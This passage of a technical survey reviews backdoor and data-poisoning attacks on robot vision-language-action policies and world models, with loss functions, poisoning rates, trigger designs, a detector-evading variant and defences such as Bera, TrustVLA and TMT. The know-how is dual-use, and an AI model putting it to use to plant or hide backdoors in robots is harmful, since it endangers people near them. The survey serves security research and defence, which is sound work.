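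It is also unclear how attack successes were counted. On long LIBERO tasks, one backdoored model had an attack success rate of 45.7% but failed 51.7% of its attempts without the trigger, so the rate can't be a plain count of failures. Syeda and Elmahallawy note that OpenVLA doesn't take joint positions as an input, so the pose presumably reached it through the camera image or a modified input.

### BEAT and its "contrastive" training

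In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) attack household agents in two simulators. A vision-language model receives images from the agent's camera and chooses among predefined high-level actions rather than controlling motors directly. The attacker fine-tunes the model and publishes it. In one simulator, the attacker wants an agent that sees a knife to abandon the user's task and put the knife on the sofa. In the other, the attacker wants the agent to pick up a vase and drop it on the floor.

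Ordinary imitation of normal and poisoned recordings worked badly. The agents often acted as if they had seen the trigger when it wasn't there, in up to 81% of trigger-free scenarios. BEAT therefore adds a second stage called contrastive trigger learning. It uses pairs of situations with the same instruction and history, in which the images differ only in whether the trigger is visible. The main term of its loss is

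$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(a_+)-r(a_-)\,]\big),\qquad r(a)=\log\pi(a\mid h,v)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h,v)$$

where $v$ is the image, $h$ is the history, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy after the first stage. The score $r(a)$ is positive if the second stage has made action $a$ more probable. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply it responds. The action $a_+$ is the one the policy should prefer to $a_-$. With the knife in view, $a_+$ is the attacker's action, and without it, $a_+$ is the normal one.

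BEAT's contrastive loss is a form of preference learning and shares little except the name with CLIP's, which matches images with captions. BEAT's loss compares two actions for the same image and uses no captions.

After both stages, two open models reached the attacker's goal in 59 to 81% of triggered scenarios, up from 40 to 69% after the first stage alone. The false activations also disappeared. Successful attacks took nine steps on average. The same agents completed only 18 to 34% of their ordinary tasks, presumably because one fixed task is easier to learn than a wide range of household requests.

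### How much poisoned data is needed

Li and colleagues tested BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA at different poisoning rates. The attack's average success rose from 61.1% at a 2% poisoning rate to 75.4% at 4%, then barely changed at 10% (75.7%). Results for individual task groups rose and fell irregularly.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for attacks that poisoned 1% of the demonstrations, or five of 500 for each group of LIBERO tasks. BackdoorVLA completed the attacker's task in 15.5% of attempts on average across four policies, and GoBA in 13.0%. An attempt counted as a success only if the object came to rest in the right place and stayed there. With GoBA, the arm nearly always moved towards the trigger object but usually failed to complete the next steps. Even so, GoBA made the robots fail the user's task about 80% of the time.

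Huang and colleagues' own attack completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of attempts, with averages between 75% and 80% on each of the four policies. Unlike the older attacks, it uses the policy's weights to optimise the trigger object's look, size and position, and it trains on clean and poisoned demonstrations through separate sets of added weights, which are merged at the end. In ordinary training, the two kinds of demonstration pulled the weights in conflicting directions in 68% of measurements, and the new method reduced this to 38%. In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues also attribute the failure of earlier attacks to such interference.

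This attacker also controls the training, so the 78.2% does not apply to someone who only contributes 1% of a dataset. On one policy and one group of tasks, the full method succeeded 86.4% of the time. Success fell to 68.8% with the optimised object but ordinary shared training, and to 20.4% with an ordinary trigger object. The 68.8% is closest to what a contributor might achieve against a policy with public weights. The comparison with GoBA and BackdoorVLA is also somewhat uneven, because on OpenVLA-OFT the new attack started from a policy that had already learned the tasks, while the older attacks started from general OpenVLA weights.

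These percentages all refer to small fine-tuning datasets. One contributor could realistically supply five bad recordings, but poisoning 1% of OpenVLA's 970,000 demonstrations would require 9,700. For CLIP, the number of poisoned pairs seemed to matter more than their share of the data. No published experiment seems to have tested whether this is also true of demonstrations.

### Four attacks re-run on SmolVLA

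Another study from November 2026 makes the older attacks look much less reliable. Syeda and Elmahallawy re-ran four of them on SmolVLA, using recordings from a small robot arm, the SO-100.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Cube sorting | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Backdoor | 20% | 86% | 74% |
| BadVLA | 20% | 38% | 82% |
| TabVLA | 2% | 38% | 73% |
| SilentDrift | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers tested the policy on recorded frames, without moving a robot arm. They gave it 100 frames that it had not trained on and counted how often its first predicted action was close to the attacker's target.

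That matters most for SilentDrift. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, had reported a 93.2% success rate in LIBERO with less than 2% of the data poisoned. Their attack exploits policies that predict a chunk of $K$ movements and carry them all out before using another camera image. If each movement is relative to the last position, and the backdoor adds a small error $\delta_i$ to each, the arm ends up off course by

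$$E=\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\delta_i$$

An error of 1 millimetre per movement becomes 5 centimetres after 50 movements, enough to make the robot miss an object. The attacker poisons only the final approach to the object, and the error starts at zero and grows smoothly.

Testing the first action in randomly chosen frames is poorly suited to such an attack. Policies for the SO-100 also usually predict absolute joint positions, and if the re-run kept that format, the errors would not have accumulated. Despite the 0% result, the trigger did affect the predicted actions, shifting them by 32 to 54 on a statistical measure of difference. The study treats anything above 1 on that measure as suspicious.

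BadVLA's two scores come from the same model at the same poisoning rate. Its original objective has no target action, so closeness to a target is an awkward measure of it. Chance may also affect the scores a lot. One of Syeda and Elmahallawy's own attacks scored 41% on pick and place at a 10% poisoning rate, 15% at a 15% rate and 43% at a 20% rate, which suggests that single training runs can differ widely.

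On pick and place, TabVLA's policy predicted the attacker's action in 73% of frames with the trigger, but also in 44% of frames without it. The trigger therefore added only 29 percentage points.

### Simulated and real arms

The table shows what each team counted as success and where it ran the tests.

| Attack | Trigger | Poisoning rate | What counts as success | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
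| GoBA | Object | 10% | Attacker's task completed | 97.0% on π0, 58.4% on OpenVLA | No result |
| BackdoorVLA | Word and object | 4% | Attacker's task completed | 48.2% on π0-fast | 50.0% on π0-fast |
| Huang and colleagues | Optimised object in simulation, blue cup on the real arm | 1% | Attacker's task completed | 80.3% on π0.5 | 57.5% on π0.5 |
| TabVLA, tested by Li and colleagues | Visual mark or object | 4% | Arm stuck in a static state | 94.0% on π0-fast | 20.0% on π0-fast |
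| State Backdoor | Starting pose | 10% | User's task fails | 43–90% on five models | 90–98% on five models |

BEAT's agents ran only in simulators. Syeda and Elmahallawy show pictures of a physical arm going off course, but they scripted its movements rather than running a poisoned policy on it.

Visual triggers have given mixed results outside simulation. When Guo and colleagues ran BadVLA on their real arm for comparison, its success rate was 54 to 76%, which they attribute to changes in lighting and viewpoint. With Fu and colleagues' purple block as the trigger, a different arm failed in 58 of 60 attempts. State Backdoor may have done so well on real hardware because its trigger, the arm's joint positions, doesn't change with the light.

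Huang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. When they added a blue cup to the scene, the arm did what the attacker wanted and put the cup on a plate in 46 of 80 attempts, and it failed the user's task in 72. Without the cup, the backdoored policy completed the user's task in 48 of 80 attempts and an untampered one in 50. They ran no trials of the untampered policy with the cup in view, so some of the 72 failures may have had other causes, but a robot is unlikely to put the wrong object on the plate 46 times by accident. Li and colleagues also found that the robot did the attacker's task nearly as often as the user's. On a Franka arm, BackdoorVLA succeeded 50% of the time, and the policy completed 60% of its ordinary attempts.

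## Backdoors in the latent state of a robot's world model

Poisoned demonstrations teach a policy to respond directly to what the robot senses with a wrong movement. Some robots first use a world model to predict where different movements would lead, then favour those with the best predicted results. An attacker who changes the predictions can change the robot's behaviour without altering its goals or the software that picks its actions. The main experiments on this ran in simulators, and the encoders they attacked are not CLIP-style because they were trained without captions.

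### How an agent predicts before it acts

One widely used design is Dreamer, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, tested on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) gives the core of its third version, DreamerV3, as three networks:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t)$$

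The vector $h_t$ is the agent's memory, which the network $f$ updates from the previous memory, the previous features $z_{t-1}$ and the last action $a_{t-1}$. The encoder $q$ combines the memory with the current camera image $x_t$ to produce the features $z_t$. The symbol $\sim$ means that the network outputs probabilities and the agent draws a sample from them. Together, $h_t$ and $z_t$ form the latent state. The third network, $p$, predicts the features without the image, so the model can simulate future steps that have no camera images yet.

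Researchers call such a predicted future "imagined". A separate network, the actor, picks an action based on the latent state. The world model then predicts the next latent state and its reward, and the cycle repeats for several steps. *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on controlling quadrotor drones, explains that DreamerV3 trains its actor entirely on these imagined sequences, adjusting it to collect more predicted reward. After training, the robot no longer needs imagined sequences, but it still needs the encoder to turn each image into a latent state for the actor.

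A planner works without an actor. In Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), *LeWorldModel*, a small Vision Transformer trained from raw pixels encodes the current image and a picture of the goal. The planner looks for the sequence of $H$ actions with the lowest cost

$$C=\lVert\hat z_H-z_g\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat z_H$ is the predicted latent state at the end of the sequence and $z_g$ is the encoded goal. It draws many random action sequences, predicts where each one ends, keeps the cheapest, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats. This search is called the cross-entropy method. The robot carries out the start of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

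### Making one action look best

In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) attack both designs as a checkpoint supplier who releases a world model and then loses all access. With DreamerV3, the victim trains a new reward predictor and actor on the released model, using only clean data. With LeWorldModel, the victim runs the usual planner with their own goal pictures. The attacker knows which kind of controller the victim uses but not the task's rewards or goals.

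BadEncoder only had to move triggered images to embeddings that a later classifier would label "truck". A controller has no fixed action for a given latent state, since its action depends on what it has learned or on what its search finds. The attacker therefore has to change both where triggered images land in latent space and what the world model predicts from there.

The first change comes from the encoder term of the training loss,

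$$L_{\text{enc}}=\lVert e(T(o))-z^\star\rVert^2$$

where $o$ is an ordinary observation, $T(o)$ is the same observation with the trigger, $e$ is the encoder, and $z^\star$ is a latent point chosen by the attacker, called the anchor. Training on this term sends every triggered observation to the anchor, whatever else is in the scene.

Three further loss terms change the model's predictions around the anchor. The loop term makes the attacker's target action lead from the anchor back to the anchor, so the model predicts nothing bad for an agent that keeps repeating that action. The trap term makes every other action lead to a bad latent state, and the sticky term makes that state hard to leave whatever the agent does next. The ordinary loss on clean data keeps the rest of the model useful.

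The victim's actor then learns the wrong action from clean data. The anchor resembles common latent states, so it comes up during imagined training. There, one action is safe and all others lead to lasting low reward, so the actor learns to choose the safe one. At deployment, the trigger makes the encoder output the anchor, and the actor takes that action. For this to work, the victim's reward predictor still has to assign low reward to the trap, which the attacker can arrange only indirectly.

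A planner doesn't learn a response in advance, so this trap doesn't transfer to it directly. The planner version keeps the encoder and loop terms but replaces the other two with a term based on a smooth approximation of the planner's search. The attacker runs this approximate search on triggered images and adjusts the world model until the search selects the target action. Additional terms preserve the model's predictions on clean images.

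### What happened to Walker

Walker is a simulated two-legged body that earns up to 1,000 points per episode for walking. The table shows average returns with and without the trigger, a red patch on the camera image. The control columns come from actors trained on clean world models. "Alignment" is the cosine similarity between the poisoned agent's action and the attacker's target.

| Task | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger | Clean, no trigger | Clean, trigger | Alignment |
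|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 961 | 42 | 940 | 940 | 1.00 |
| Cheetah run | 861 | 1 | 887 | 875 | 1.00 |
| Quadruped walk | 519 | 209 | 591 | 585 | 0.95 |
| Walker run | 445 | 40 | 579 | 540 | 0.33 |

The patch hardly affects a clean model, so the backdoor causes nearly all of the damage. The comparison is imperfect because the clean models in the table had also gone through a round of fine-tuning. But in a separate Walker test that varied the lookahead used to train the actor, the poisoned agent scored 42 under the trigger every time, and the clean one scored between 882 and 945.

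Quadruped has 12 action dimensions instead of six, and the trigger brought only eight of them close to their targets. Poisoning also hurt performance without the trigger. An actor trained on the poisoned model averaged 519, compared with 697 for one trained on an unpoisoned model, and a loss of a quarter could make a buyer suspicious.

Walker run tests whether the attack transfers to a different task. The attacker prepared the model with a target action for walking, and the victim then trained an actor to run. The trigger still ruined the run, but only four of the six action dimensions followed the target while the other two went strongly in the opposite direction, giving an alignment of about $(4-2)/6=0.33$. Riaño and colleagues suspect that the actor learned a posture more natural for running. An attacker who doesn't know the task can apparently still cause failure but has less control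 over what the robot does.

Removing the loss terms one at a time on Walker walk shows how much each contributes.

| Term removed | Return, no trigger | Return, trigger | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 961 | 42 | 1.00 |
| Encoder | 952 | 942 | −0.31 |
| Loop | 943 | 41 | 0.26 |
| Trap | 743 | 52 | −0.04 |
| Sticky | 946 | 50 | 0.85 |

The trigger has almost no effect without the encoder term, because the actor never receives the anchor. Without the loop or the trap, Walker still collapses but no longer performs the target action, an untargeted failure like BadVLA's.

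### The planner, and a less tidy control

The planner attack worked on four simulated tasks, with alignment between 0.69 and 0.95. When the task was to push a block into position, the trigger patch cut poisoned models' success from 82% to 1%, while clean models' success fell only from 96% to 94%. On Reacher, where a two-joint arm has to reach a target, the poisoned model's success fell from 78% to 11%. But the same patch lowered a clean model's success from 81% to 52%, so a good part of the drop may have occurred because the patch was unfamiliar. Alignment is better evidence of the backdoor on this task, since it was 0.95 in the poisoned model and about zero in the clean one.

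The encoder term matters less here when the trigger is easy to see. On Reacher, the red patch still produced an alignment of 0.82 without the encoder term, because the planner keeps using the poisoned predictions at deployment, and those predictions alone can move the triggered image to the anchor. With faint noise as the trigger, alignment fell to −0.21 without the term.

A change in the arm's colour, a blue tint over the image and faint noise also worked as triggers on Reacher. When the noise was very faint, the attack still took control, but success without the trigger fell to 45% on average and varied greatly between runs. The encoder evidently has to distinguish triggered images from clean ones. Riaño and colleagues did not print any trigger or photograph it with a real camera.

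Three of the four poisoned DreamerV3 models fell within the normal range on every check of prediction quality when compared with seven clean models, and the fourth stood out clearly. A buyer who tests a model on clean data would miss successful poisoning, though the tests would catch some failed attempts.

### Repairing the world model

Riaño and colleagues tried to repair both kinds of agent without access to the trigger, by fine-tuning on clean data, pruning neurons, or training the model to imitate a briefly fine-tuned copy of itself. On Reacher, the three repairs based on fine-tuning cut the share of triggered steps that closely followed the attacker's action from 95% to between 27% and 39%. With the patch in view, however, the repaired planners completed at most 8% of tasks, compared with 52% for a clean planner. The repairs had weakened the attacker's control over the robot's actions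 without restoring its ability to complete tasks.

The same repairs worked even less well on Walker. After ordinary clean fine-tuning, the agent scored 946 without the trigger and 24 with it, and it still took the attacker's action at every triggered step. Much more aggressive fine-tuning removed the effect, with scores of 648 without the trigger and 670 with it, but cut normal performance by about a third. A clean model scored only 156 after the same treatment, which suggests that updates this strong have unpredictable results, so a builder who doesn't know whether a model is poisoned would be unlikely to risk them.

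### TrojanWorld puts the trigger in the scene

An attacker needs access to the camera feed to paste a patch onto the camera image. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead use a magenta sphere that the simulator renders as part of the scene. They call the trigger physical, although it exists only in simulation and the robot passes through it.

The attacker starts with a trained agent, freezes its actor or planner, and changes only the world model. For an actor, the first loss term measures how far its action is from the target action when the sphere is visible, and training passes this error back through the frozen actor to the world model. For a planner, the first term raises the predicted scores of plans that begin with the target action above those of the strongest competing plans. A second term keeps the agent's decisions close to the original ones when the sphere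 has never appeared. A third, which the team calls causal propagation, continues to push the agent towards the target action in the steps after the sphere has gone.

The victim in *TrojanWorld*'s tests uses the decision module that the attacker trained against, so the tests don't show that the backdoor would survive if the victim trained a new one. The central result of *When the World Lies* is that its backdoor does survive this retraining.

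The sphere appeared halfway through each episode and stayed for 16% of it. Huang and colleagues measured the distance between the agent's action and the target action, where zero is a perfect match. Averaged over two standard control tasks, the distance for the poisoned DreamerV3 agent was 0.03 while the sphere was visible and 0.14 after it disappeared. For an unpoisoned agent, it was 0.96 in both periods. Poisoning did not reduce normal performance. The other six tasks showed the same pattern, though the effect was mostly weaker, and each figure is based on only ten episodes per task.

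In Finger Spin, one of the two tasks, a simulated finger has to keep an object turning. The sphere reduced the agent's return by 50%. It appeared after the first half of the episode, so the agent must have earned almost no reward from then on, even long after the sphere had gone. Without the propagation term, the return fell by 21%, not much more than the share of the episode in which the sphere was visible.

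The attack depends on the sphere's position. On a drawer-opening task with R2-Dreamer, a relative of DreamerV3, moving the sphere 2 centimetres in any of the tested directions increased the error. The agent then failed 67 to 100% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, compared with 100% when the sphere was in its original position. The team did not test changes in light and viewpoint, which a real room would add.

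They also tried three defences on Finger Spin. Pruning 15% of the network and then retraining it on clean data reduced the loss of return from 50% to 28%, mostly by weakening the effect after the sphere had gone. While the sphere was visible, the agent still followed the target almost exactly. A version of Neural Cleanse had almost no effect, and SHINE reduced the agent's normal return by a third and left the attack intact.

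### Why one effect ends with its trigger and the other can outlast it

In *When the World Lies*, the attacker's control ends when the patch disappears. Riaño and colleagues showed the patch to the Reacher planner for 100 steps mid-episode. Alignment with the target was 0.02 before, 0.88 during and 0.06 after, and the arm then completed its task every time.

The loss explains most of this. Its encoder term applies only to triggered observations, and no term rewards the target action after the trigger is gone. The encoder then maps the next clean image to an ordinary latent state, and the planner plans again from there.

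DreamerV3 has a memory, so a trace of the trigger could stay in $h_t$ and affect later actions, but on Walker walk it didn't. *TrojanWorld* produced a lasting effect in the same agent by training for one. When Huang and colleagues left out the propagation term on Finger Spin, the distance from the target after the sphere's removal rose from 0.01 to 0.80, close to the unpoisoned agent's 0.93. On the drawer task, it rose only to 0.61, so some influence can remain without the term. The training objective seems to determine how much of the trigger's effect persists.

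Results from TD-MPC2, a planner that uses only a short stretch of recent images, support the same explanation. *TrojanWorld* controlled it while the sphere was visible, but on the two standard tasks its distance from the target afterwards was 0.87, almost the same as an unpoisoned agent's 0.88. Keeping the sphere in view throughout Finger Spin raised the loss of return from 18% to nearly 100%. Huang and colleagues also plotted the latent states of two agents with memory and found that these states stayed in a region associated with the target action after the sphere had gone. They present this as a plausible picture of the mechanism, not a proof.

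### Poisoning the experience a world model learns from

The attacks above need control of the weights. A robot that keeps fine-tuning its world model on new recordings also gives an opening to someone who can tamper with the recordings. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who can alter up to 10% of them. Each record contains a state $s$, an action $a$ and the state $s'$ that followed, and the world model $P$ learns by minimising

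$$L=\sum_{(s,a,s')}\lVert s'-P(s,a)\rVert_2^2$$

This loss treats the recorded outcome as the truth, and the attacker changes only $s'$.

The attack first searches for a world model that is close to the real dynamics but leads the planner into bad decisions. It then picks false outcomes that make ordinary fine-tuning move the victim's model toward this harmful one. Each false outcome is chosen to differ from the victim model's prediction by about as much as real outcomes normally do. The attack aims to make the robot perform worse all the time, without a trigger or a target action.

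Hu and colleagues fine-tuned TD-MPC2 on 5,000 records, of which the attacker could alter 500. Average return fell on all 12 tasks, by between 4% for a running cheetah and 25% for a running dog. Random alterations lowered the dog's return from 637 to 607, while designed alterations lowered it to 478. But on two of the 12 tasks, random alterations did more harm than designed ones. These losses are modest next to Walker's collapse, partly because the team chose settings that favour stealth.

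A detector that looks for unusual prediction errors along a recording did no better than chance on the two tasks tested. TRIM, a defence that drops the records with the largest errors during training, made the damage worse on the walking humanoid, perhaps because it dropped clean records. In the main tests, the attacker altered encoded states, but a robot's log might hold camera images. The team has only early results for attacks that start from raw observations.

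Poisoned recordings can also plant a backdoor. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) fine-tuned a video world model for driving on altered clips. They added an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the first four frames of each clip and left the next four unaltered, so the model learned to predict that this rider vanishes.

With 5% of the clips poisoned, the model's predicted future left out the rider in 92.5% of tests. A separate module, trained only on correct driving paths, used the world model's features to plan the car's route. In 86.2% of tests, the prediction left out the rider and the planned route did not slow down or give way, compared with 12.5% for a model fine-tuned on clean clips. The trigger was not perfectly specific, since a rider in blue caused the same failure 24.6% of the time and a yellow bicycle 31.4%. Shuai and colleagues evaluated the planned routes on recorded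 scenes, without driving them in a car.

This is good evidence that a false prediction can pass into a planner that nobody has tampered with. If the robot then learns from its actions, the damage may last. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the last phase of a world-model backdoor, in which the system stores the result of the attack as legitimate experience.

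A world model can do harm even when its weights have not been poisoned. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) consider a company that sells robot recordings showing only safe behaviour. The company alters the frames slightly, so that a world model starting from them predicts nonsense unless the agent takes the attacker's chosen action. This punishes every other action, much as the trap does in *When the World Lies*, but through the input instead of the weights. The team trained policies inside DINO-WM, a world model built on DINOv2, with 5% of the starting states altered. In a simple navigation task, the policies moved towards the bottom right corner when the trigger appeared and performed normally without it.

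The same team tried to make Cosmos-Predict 2.5, which generates robot videos from a written instruction, show a dangerous action instead of the requested one by altering its starting frames. The success rate ranged from 5% to 100% across nine objects when the instruction was vague and the camera angle unfamiliar, but only from 0% to 25% when the instruction was specific and the angle familiar. The generated videos were too flawed to train a vision-language-action policy, so the attack remains a proof of concept for those policies.

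### The resemblance to a backdoored CLIP

Triggered images gather in one region of a poisoned CLIP's embedding space, as Carlini and Terzis measured, and the encoder term in *When the World Lies* produces the same geometry on purpose. For any two observations $u$ and $v$,

$$\lVert e(T(u))-e(T(v))\rVert\le\lVert e(T(u))-z^\star\rVert+\lVert e(T(v))-z^\star\rVert$$

so if both triggered observations land near the anchor, they must also land near each other. BadEncoder is the closest relative among the attacks on CLIP, with a reference image in place of the anchor, and Riaño and colleagues acknowledge the connection.

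This analogy covers only where the encoder places triggered inputs, because an attacker on a world model also has to shape the predictions that follow. Liu and colleagues list contrastive backdoors among the attacks that can corrupt a robot's latent state. That is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

If a builder trained a clean world model on top of a frozen, backdoored CLIP encoder, the trigger would probably still give the planner a false starting point, and the robot might fail. The robot would be unlikely to make the attacker's chosen movement, because nobody would have altered the world model's predictions. Results on Reacher for the attack without its planner-specific term fit this guess. The robot's success rate under the trigger was 4%, but alignment with the attacker's target was only 0.14.

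The resemblance extends to detection. Riaño and colleagues adapted DECREE to search for patterns that make a world model's latent states cluster together. The adapted method completely separated poisoned from clean models when it was given the attacker's anchor. A real defender wouldn't have the anchor, and without it the two groups' scores overlapped.

They also applied STRIP's test, which blends the image with clean ones, to the encoder's output. It caught the standard attack perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. They then trained a version of the backdoor that switches off when the image is blended, and the AUC fell to 0.49, no better than guessing. Detecting an attack would also solve only part of the problem, since a robot that rejects its camera image still has to act at the next step.

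## Detecting and removing backdoors in robots

An image classifier that detects a trigger can refuse to answer, but a robot arm holding a knife can cause harm whether it stops, lets go or carries on. The defences tested so far mostly protect vision-language-action models that an attacker backdoored while training the policy.

### Why robots are harder to protect than classifiers

Detectors like STRIP look for a predicted class that stays the same when the picture is altered. A robot policy outputs continuous movements that change from step to step, so there is no fixed class to check. A backdoor can also make the robot perform normal-looking movements, such as reaching and grasping, on the wrong object. *TMT* left STRIP out of its real-robot comparison because STRIP's repeated runs took longer than the robot had for each decision.

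Small errors matter more too. Suppose a defence leaves each movement off by a small amount $e$, and each step multiplies the error already present by $a$. After $H$ steps, the total error is

$$E_H=e\,(1+a+\dots+a^{H-1})=e\,\frac{a^H-1}{a-1}$$

If $e$ is 1 millimetre, then after 50 steps the arm is 1 centimetre off when $a$ is 0.9, but more than a metre off when $a$ is 1.1.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this kind of growth can occur even when the robot's own dynamics damp disturbances. For some tasks, any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from demonstrations makes larger errors when it runs than it does on the demonstrations, and the ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps. The demonstrations don't show how the system reacts away from the expert's path, so a correction that steadies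 one possible system can destabilise another. With discrete outputs such as words, the growth is at most polynomial. Policies that output several movements at once, as OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 do, can avoid the worst case. The proof concerns ordinary learning errors, but an imperfect repair leaves small errors of the same kind.

### What should the robot do after an alarm?

The best evidence on whether a robot can recover from a failing attempt comes from ordinary failures. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the simulator's state throughout 66 failed attempts by OpenVLA-OFT, then restarted from the saved points to see what could still have worked. Only 14 attempts had a point from which the policy had an estimated chance of success of at least 50% if it just continued. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm freezes, lets go if necessary, backs away and tries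 again, raised that number to 34. The same script lowered the chances of success in some other conditions.

They also calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if it stops and starts over after every alarm. In simplified form, the limit is

$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{R}$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that would fail, $d$ is the share of failures the detector catches, $S$ is the average cost saved by stopping a failure early, and $R$ is the extra cost of an unnecessary stop. Even a perfect detector that caught every failure immediately could afford false alarms in only 2.0 to 3.3% of successful attempts. This calculation counts time and resets but not damage, so a backdoor that makes a robot drop a knife would justify more false alarms. But triggers are probably much rarer than ordinary failures, which makes $p$ smaller and lowers the limit.

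*Body and Soul* (2026) cites a study that predicted a robot policy's failures early, but found that none of four interventions reliably improved its success. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that successful demonstrations alone may not teach a robot to recover, which is one likely reason for this result. *ActFovea* (2026) describes a safeguard that replans when camera images arrive late and stops the robot when the feed stays frozen. The safeguard raised task success from 83.1% to 90.1% when movements drifted off course, but the tests did not include backdoors.

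Recovery from a backdoor may be easier in one respect, because the policy can still do the task when the trigger is absent. If a defence can remove the trigger from the input, the policy can produce the next movement.

### Painting over the trigger

*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, February 2026) took this approach in a defence called Bera. Bera relies on attention, the weights that set how much each token influences the others. In a backdoored policy's early layers, attention looked about the same with and without the trigger. In later layers, it moved from the objects needed for the task to the trigger.

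The defender first collects image-token features from about a fifth of the robot's successful episodes and calculates their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For each token $b_j$ in a new image, Bera then calculates

$$s_j=(b_j-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(b_j-\mu)$$

Bera scores each token by its squared distance from the average, scaled by how much clean tokens vary in each direction. It also sorts the tokens into six groups by the attention they receive. It uses six groups to match the arm's six joints, although it is unclear why the two should be related. Bera flags tokens as suspicious if they are both unusual and in the group that receives the most attention. A decoder trained to fill in missing parts of pictures paints over the flagged tokens, and the policy acts on the result.

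The method assumes that the defender can read the policy's features and attention, that the reference episodes contain no triggers, and that the trigger covers a small part of the image.

Li and colleagues tested Bera on real robots with two policies (OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA) and four tasks, such as grasping a can. The trigger was a checkerboard covering 10% of the view. Bera reduced how often the trigger produced the attacker's unsafe movement, such as hitting the table, from 90–97% to 3–13%. Task success without the trigger fell by at most one trial in 30.

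Robots did not always complete the task when a defence prevented the unsafe movement. With Bera, DexGraspVLA completed 74% of triggered trials on average, compared with about 86% of clean ones. The gap was much larger with DeDe, an older defence that masks random parts of the image. When the task was to pull out a tissue, DeDe cut the rate of unsafe movements to 23%, but the robot completed the task in only 17% of trials. Riaño and colleagues found a similar gap in repaired world models.

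The paper doesn't report separate detection or false-alarm rates, so the small drop in success on clean inputs is the only sign of how often Bera disturbs harmless images. Bera worked less well against a red bottle cap trigger, which looked natural in the scene.

It is also unclear how well Bera would work with a backdoored CLIP-style encoder. The paper lists a ViT-B/16 for OpenVLA, but the released model uses SigLIP and DINOv2. In the paper's reconstruction formula, the decoder also receives the encoder's embedding of the unmasked image. If an attack like BadEncoder had changed that embedding, part of the decoder's input would be corrupted.

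Fu and colleagues also paint over triggers, but locate them using the uncertainty pattern they found in backdoored policies. Their defence, TrustVLA, scores this pattern and raises an alarm when the score leaves its normal range. It then masks small regions of the image to find one whose removal returns the score to normal, and fills that region in. On LIBERO, it detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered attempts with BadVLA and all 2,000 with INFUSE, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean attempts for either attack. The success rate with the trigger in view rose from zero to between 84% and 98%, depending on the attack and the group of tasks.

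Giving TrustVLA the exact position of BadVLA's trigger raised average success from 90.2% to 96.1%, which means many of the remaining failures came from painting over the wrong area. On the physical arm, the defended π0.5 put the strawberries in the bowl in 15 of 30 triggered attempts and stacked the blocks in 24 of 30. Without the trigger, the same backdoored policy succeeded 17 and 28 times, respectively.

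If TrustVLA can't find a small region that explains the alarm, it halts the robot. Fu and colleagues report no tests of how safe halting is, for instance when the arm is carrying something.

### TMT and unfamiliar tasks

A detector tuned on a few tasks may mistake a new task for an attack. *TMT* (October 2026) tries to avoid this with two checks on the policy's internal features. It needs recordings of the policy working without a trigger, but not an example of the trigger or a clean copy of the policy.

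The first check looks at the tokens entering the language model. A network $f$ learns from clean tokens mixed with random noise. When there is no noise, its ideal output is the tokens with their signs reversed, so the score is

$$s=\frac{\lVert X+f(X,0;c)\rVert^2}{N\,d}$$

Here $X$ contains the $N$ tokens, each a list of $d$ numbers. The zero means no noise has been added, and $c$ is the average of the tokens from the previous decision. The score is low for tokens like those in the recordings and tends to be higher for unfamiliar ones.

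The second check predicts how the tokens' features change between one pair of neighbouring layers and averages the largest prediction errors. TMT chooses this pair after the first check flags a run on a familiar task. It confirms that the layer changes are also abnormal, then picks the pair with the largest deviation. After that, TMT raises an alarm if either check's score exceeds a threshold set on clean runs. The results on unfamiliar tasks therefore assume that the backdoor has already activated on a familiar task and that TMT caught it.

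The team fitted the detectors on three long LIBERO tasks and tested them on others, using backdoored OpenVLA-OFT policies. The table shows the share of triggered attempts detected, then the share of clean attempts with at least one false alarm. The team adapted ReDiffuser and FIPER from methods for spotting unusual or failing behaviour.

| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |
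| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.3% | 22.8% / 0% |
| FIPER | 0% / 1.7% | 5.1% / 1.1% | 26.0% / 0% |
| STRIP | 22.6% / 0% | 4.0% / 0% | 0.8% / 2.0% |

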